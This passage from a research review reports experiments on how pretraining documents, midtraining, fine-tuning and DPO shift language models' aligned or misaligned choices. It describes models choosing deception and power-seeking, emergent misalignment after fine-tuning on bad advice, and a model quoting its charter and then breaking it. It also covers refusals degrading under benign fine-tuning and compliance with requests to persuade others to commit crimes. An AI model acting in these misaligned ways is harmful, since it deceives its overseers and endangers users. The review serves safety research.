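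| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training | Rise in log-odds of the aligned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 0.2 |
| Misalignment upsampled | 50.8% | 20.9% | 1.4 |
| Alignment upsampled | 9.2% | 9.3% | 0.0 |

The aligned documents still had a large effect after post-training. The model that had seen them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in these questions, which might have made the test too easy. But on 1,503 other questions, for which the researchers wrote no documents, the rates after post-training were 7% and 31%.

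The changes during post-training do not look like amplification. If post-training had multiplied each model's log-odds, the model that started at 9% would have improved the most and the one at 51% would have stayed near even odds. Instead, the best model did not improve and the worst improved the most. The changes also don't fit an equal shift for every model.

The model that had read about misaligned AI even ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. They attribute the best model's lack of progress to a mismatch in the data, since the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests. Without a system prompt, the best model got slightly worse, from 9%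 to 13%.

The benefit of misaligned documents depends on when they are added. Misaligned choices rose to 67% when the researchers added the documents only in the last 9% of base model training, and to 74% when they added them only in a short extra stage at the very end. Post-training lowered these rates to 42% and 43%, still worse than the unfiltered model's 34%. Even so, ordinary post-training was enough to move both models from mostly misaligned choices to mostly aligned ones.

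Adding aligned documents late in training also worked. A final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic, reduced misaligned choices to 1%, though the rate rose to 9% after post-training. Developers could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. It lowered average ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, at least in these small models. Fiction with admirable AI characters had much less effect than documents about specific decisions.

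The alignment gains survived further fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, but they did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

A rate near 50% on a two-option test may also reflect guessing more than any disposition. The models with rates of 45% and 51% could therefore have hardly any leaning on these questions, which would make them easier to change than a model that firmly prefers the misaligned action. The tests don't measure what the models would do over a long task, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning.

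### Larger models and conflicting examples

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training without safety training.

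On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. On chat tests, both sets of documents produced alignment scores at least as high as the baseline's. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to the model. That would also help explain why the smaller model fed misaligned examples did so well after post-training.

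Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how easily later training can undo such a shift. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models first read roughly 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who minimize cost. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice.

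In later tests where the principles conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about it. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the cheaper crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, a drop of 4.1 in log-odds. In the reverse experiment, a few charter-following examples reduced the cost-minimizing model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

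Reading about the charter also did not reliably teach models rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. These charter documents included examples of models following the two rules, and replacing the examples with descriptions made the gains even smaller. The setting is artificial, and most results come from one training run each. Still, a developer whose model behaves as intended only slightly more than half the time should not assume that it will continue to do so.

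### Where values arise in post-training

If one stage of training sets a model's values and later stages mostly reinforce them, the balance among those values has to change early. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tested whether training works this way, using four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. At many points during training, the models answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer took a supportive, opposing or neutral stance on the issue.

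Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot. The change was nearly complete within the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points instead.

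The next stage, training on preferred and rejected responses, usually changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which both responses in a pair tend to take a similar stance. However, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, so their description of the changes as "minimal" doesn't fit every case.

They then built pairs in which one response clearly supported a position and the other clearly opposed it. Under direct preference optimization (DPO), support on immigration rose by 53 points when the supportive response was preferred. When the opposing response was preferred, the model moved only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance. The researchers describe this as amplifying a stance the model already holds.

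The formula for DPO points to a push instead. Let *p* be the starting model, *q* the model in training, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(β × m), with m = ln(q(y⁺)/q(y⁻)) − ln(p(y⁺)/p(y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant. The quantity *m* is the rise in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss depends only on this rise, wherever the model started. An equal push can still produce the observed asymmetry. For example, adding 2.5 to the log-odds takes a stance from 40% to 89%, but takes one at 5% only to 39%.

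A test on much larger models also points to fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes training the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on only the company's fine-tuning data. The resulting models scored much like the released versions on tests of harmful responses, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, and the results may reflect how Google used reinforcement learning more than what reinforcement learning can do.

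### Testing the disposition that matters

A developer can also misjudge whether a model is more likely than not to behave well, because the answer may change with the kind of request. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, leading models refuse virtually all direct requests for help with a crime, but many readily complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, complied with almost every persuasion request in the test. A developer who had measured only direct requests would expect amplification to make such a model safer, but it would make the model less safe on persuasion requests.

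A model's stated values can be equally misleading. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave similar answers in chat tests. Both versions' answers showed knowledge of the rules, and they stated a preference for the rules over profit at about the same rate. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

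### Measuring before amplifying

Developers should therefore measure the disposition before any amplification, shift the balance if necessary, and measure again afterward. The test inputs should match the intended use, including its system prompt, tools and typical conversation length, and the results for individual requests matter more than the average.

When a model is almost as likely to refuse a request as to comply, a small sample can easily show the wrong majority. If a model refuses a request 40% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that it will refuse in at least 11 of 20 draws and so appear to lean toward refusal. With 100 draws, the chance of a misleading majority is below 2%.

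If the measurement shows that the unwanted response is more common, the developer needs a method that pushes the model toward the wanted one, such as steering toward refusal or further training. In experiments by Anthropic, training models on documents about the intended behavior and then on examples of it reduced harmful actions in agent tests more than training on the examples alone, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the training domains.

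One alternative is to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data, but Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. A developer therefore can't assume that cleaning the dataset has changed the model's disposition.

Rechecking is necessary even when the later training has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic first assessed alignment during training with its Claude 4 models, and it found several problems, including harmful actions by models working as agents (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

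The recheck has to cover behavior as well as internal representations. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model, including models that complied with most harmful requests. But a few tokens later, just before the response begins, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. The remaining distance was smaller in models whose compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87.
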